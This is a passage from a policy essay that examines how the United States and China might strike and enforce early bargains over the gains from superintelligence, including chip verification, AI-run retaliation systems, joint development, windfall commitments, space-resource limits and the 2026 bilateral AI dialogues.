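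Tracking chips is already difficult. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. New American rules target both sources, but under those forecasts an inspector who counted only the legally imported chips inside China would have missed well over a third of the country's advanced computing power.

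Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap*. They think a state project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, the conditions under which verification has worked in the past. This looks doubtful in 2026, because private companies build the most advanced models and sell them to ordinary customers. Balanced growth is also harder to verify than a ban, because inspectors have to measure how much each side has instead of checking whether something banned exists.

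Their main argument is that states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected others to. A race could provoke a rival to attack before it loses, and developers in a hurry could lose control of their AI. The resulting concentration of power might also destroy the winner's political system. Racing creates these risks whoever is ahead, but they matter mainly before anyone has built superintelligence. A state that already controls one has run most of these risks, so it gains little from a promise to avoid them.

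### Renegotiating in stages

A first agreement could cover only the resources that states are likely to use within, say, twenty years, and commit them to negotiating the rest near the end of that period. This limits the damage if either side misjudges what it is signing. Fearon's model also suggests that states settle sooner when less of the future depends on the terms.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives Intelsat as a successful example of starting with interim agreements. The agreements that created this global satellite network in the 1960s were interim, which helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. The members started negotiating permanent terms five years later, and these took effect after another four years. The permanent terms gave the United States less control than it had at first, so renegotiation does not always favour the leader. But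 other countries were catching up in satellites by then, whereas an AI leader might be increasing its lead.

An expiry date also creates a reason to race. Whichever side is stronger when the agreement expires can demand better terms in the next one, so both may spend the last years building up their strength, and the agreement may collapse early. The parties could weaken this incentive by agreeing that the old terms continue until both accept new ones. By contrast, any party to the central Arctic fishing agreement can end it at the end of a term by objecting. However, governments may hesitate to sign an agreement that continues by default because it is close to permanent.

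Forethought suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. Reviews would then come more often when AI was changing the world quickly. That would help if the first terms proved unwise, but it would also mean reviewing them just as one side was pulling ahead.

### AI systems that bind their makers

Each government could give an AI system the power to retaliate against a breach even if retaliation no longer served the government's interests. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" worked on the same principle and was designed to launch nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. An AI system, however, could match its response to the size of the breach. Governments could also install systems to punish their own breaches. The United States, for instance, might install one able to seriously damage the US economy if the government broke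 the agreement.

This would deter the winner of Forethought's 10,000 units from breaking an even split only if the damage were worth at least 5,000 units and the winner could not switch the system off. The other side would also have to be able to confirm both conditions. Inspection is still a problem, because an inspector now has to understand what a rival's AI would do in circumstances that have never arisen. A leader might also build new industry out of the system's reach, or use better AI to disable it.

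Such a system could also punish a breach that had not happened. If it had a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year, the chance of at least one such mistake over fifty years would be about 40 per cent.

### A jointly built enforcer

The United States and China could instead build a separate force strong enough to defeat whichever country broke the treaty, and have AI systems bound by the treaty's terms control it. A human-run force of this kind has never been feasible between great powers, because capturing it would be worth more than anything it protected. Forethought thinks AI might change this, since engineers from both countries could design the controlling systems together and check those systems' motives.

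Nobody can yet check an advanced AI system's motives with enough confidence to trust it to enforce a bargain. The enforcer would also have to grow stronger as the parties did. A force that could defeat either party when they signed might be too weak five years later if one economy had grown tenfold. It would therefore need its own growing share of chips and factories, which the leading state would have to keep supplying.

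A less drastic method is to merge functions that both countries perform separately, so that each depends on the other. European countries did this with trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currency, partly to make war between them less likely. Dependence makes leaving harder but does not prevent it, as Britain showed when it left the European Union in 2020. A state with very capable AI could also be much faster than Britain at replacing what its partner had supplied.

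### Developing frontier AI together

According to Forethought's summary, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the major powers develop frontier AI jointly. If they share ownership of the technology that would decide the contest, no power wins it alone, and none has to hand over its gains afterwards. This addresses the objection more directly than the other methods do.

A joint project requires both governments to contribute their best researchers and much of their computing power, and to be confident that the other has no secret project. The partners would also need rules for a break-up. Giving each a copy of the latest model would not be enough, because the country with more chips could run more copies and pull ahead.

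Forethought considers a joint project with China extremely infeasible in the current political climate, although it notes that old enemies have become allies before, as Britain and France did in the early 1900s. It also warns that a single project could become powerful enough to increase the risk of autocracy. If two rivals agreed to share everything, everyone else, including their own citizens, might then have nobody to turn to.

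### Promising less

States could also promise less. The new calculations in the table below use Forethought's model at even odds to compare what a deal is worth to each power beforehand with what the winner later gains by breaking it.

| Units guaranteed to the loser | Units left for the winner | Value of the deal to each side beforehand | Winner's gain from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10,000 | 100 | – |
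| 100 | 9,900 | 995 | 100 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 2,179 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A guarantee of only 5 per cent makes the deal worth more than twenty times as much as the contest. The temptation to break it is a tenth of what it would be under an even split, so a penalty too small to protect an even split might still protect this smaller share. I think this makes modest guarantees the most promising kind of early bargain between states, if states fear losing as much as they do in the model. But a loser with 5 per cent would be too weak to defend its share, so it would still depend on the winner's restraint or on one of the mechanisms above.

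### Who would have to keep the main pledges

Companies, as well as states, could make promises. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would commit in advance to give away part of any profits that amounted to a noticeable share of world output. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company has promised 20 per cent of its profits above 1 per cent of that. If it made $3 trillion in profit in a year, it would owe $400 billion. Such a promise costs a company almost nothing to make while profits that large seem very unlikely.

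A winning company, unlike a winning state, would be subject to courts that could hold it to its promise. Its managers could still try to move profits into a business that the promise did not cover. If the company became more powerful than the government, the courts could no longer enforce the promise.

OpenAI made such a promise and later changed it under pressure. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit that controlled it. In 2025, when the company was worth far more, it replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about a quarter of them. State officials reviewed the change and allowed it. OpenAI had not won the AI race and needed new investors, so this isn't a clear example of a winner breaking its word. But it shows that a cap on extreme profits becomes harder to keep once investors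 think such profits are possible.

Forethought suggests that the United States could commit to sharing the benefits of AGI and respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that they feel less need to race. In one version, China lets the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone in return for these promises, and each side verifies compliance by tracking chips or researchers. Forethought argues that this would serve American interests too, because a guaranteed 80 per cent of an enormous prize is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it.

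That is a good reason for the United States to make the promise, but it no longer applies once the United States has won. The sequence makes this worse, because China would have to hold back first and the United States would hand over China's share later. A mutual commitment to respect each other and divide the benefits would be more balanced on paper, but the winner would still be the one that had to give something up. Handing over part of the share early would help, as the United States did under the fur seal convention. For AI, this might mean transferring computing power or company stock while the outcome is still open.

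Forethought suggests limits on claiming or using space resources that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. The limits could ban certain uses or require several countries to approve them. A clause in a new law that applied only beyond the solar system might meet little opposition, because few officials expect anyone to go there soon. The state or company best able to exploit space would have to obey the limits.

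The triggers would be hard to apply. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, put the space economy at about $600 billion in 2024, already roughly half of 1 per cent of world output. That figure includes satellite television and navigation services, and almost none of it comes from resources in space. Deciding whether an intelligence explosion had begun would be even harder, because the leading developer would have the best evidence and the strongest reason to deny that it had. An outside body would need access to that developer's systems to decide.

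A conditional rule imposes no burden until the threshold is reached, so nobody learns beforehand whether the likely winner will obey it. The Moon Agreement similarly postponed its rules, and the leading space powers did not join. Forethought also suggests setting rules for today's small uses of space resources that would still work on a large scale. This would at least give states some practice in following them.

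### Objections to binding states early

Governments might agree to terms that they would have rejected if they had understood what they were giving up. A homeowner who never claims on an insurance policy may also regret buying it, but they understood the deal when they made it. Forethought compares the governments' position to that of Russians in the 1990s, when the state gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people did not understand what the vouchers might be worth and sold them for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

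Forethought proposes several safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. One is to cap the share of what anyone eventually receives that deals can cover, for example at 10 per cent. Another is to let a court or an agreed AI model cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. A cap would suit states too, since the table above shows that small guarantees can be valuable. I am more doubtful about cancellation, because a winning state would have an incentive to claim that it had misjudged the terms, and no court has authority over it.

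A deal between the United States and China also leaves out everyone else. Forethought argues for early deals on the assumption that they hurt nobody outside them, but two powers that divided the solar system between themselves would leave more than 180 countries with nothing. If they divided it into territories, they would also violate the 1967 ban on appropriation, which binds them both. A defender could reply that the excluded countries would do no better if one power took everything, and could hope to trade with two powers instead of depending on one. But this does not show that those countries should accept a two-party deal when a wider one is possible. If the chip-making countries that Forethought lists (Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan) want a share, they should ask for it while the leaders still need them.

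One response to Forethought's March 2026 paper questions whether states need early deals. After enough reflection, some kinds of agents might compensate the losers without a prior agreement, because they would have wanted the winner to do the same if they had lost. On this view, early deals are acceptable as long as they give way to a better settlement that wiser agents reach later. This avoids locking in bad terms, but it helps the loser only if the winner is such an agent. I would not rely on that, because no frontier case in the historical record shows a state compensating the losers without having agreed to do so.

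### What the United States and China have agreed

After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Officials first discussed the subject during trade talks in September, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Later that month, when President Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says the White House calls this the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November.

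Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but not to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive rules. One suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could trigger a notification. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. Doubt about who will win seems to be a reason to keep competing here, rather than a reason to insure against losing, as it is in Forethought's model.

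Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue would cover the incident channel, ways of testing advanced models and ways of keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. If both governments follow the agreement, they could not use AI systems that launch major military retaliation on their own, one of the ways Forethought hopes to make a larger bargain hold.

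Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that at the same press conference Trump said "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred abbreviation for AI. Bessent said that the United States was ahead and had to stay there. That month, the US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry said this violated the two leaders' understandings. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida.

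Published accounts of these talks mention no commitment to divide the gains from AI and no discussion of space resources. In the September agreement, "benefits" are only a topic for discussion. The nearest thing to sharing is a set of AI partnerships that China formed in July with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). China may share some technology with these countries now, but that does not commit it to sharing if it wins. Governments are negotiating over space resources separately in the UN working group, where the clause on dividing the benefits was among those disputed in 2025.
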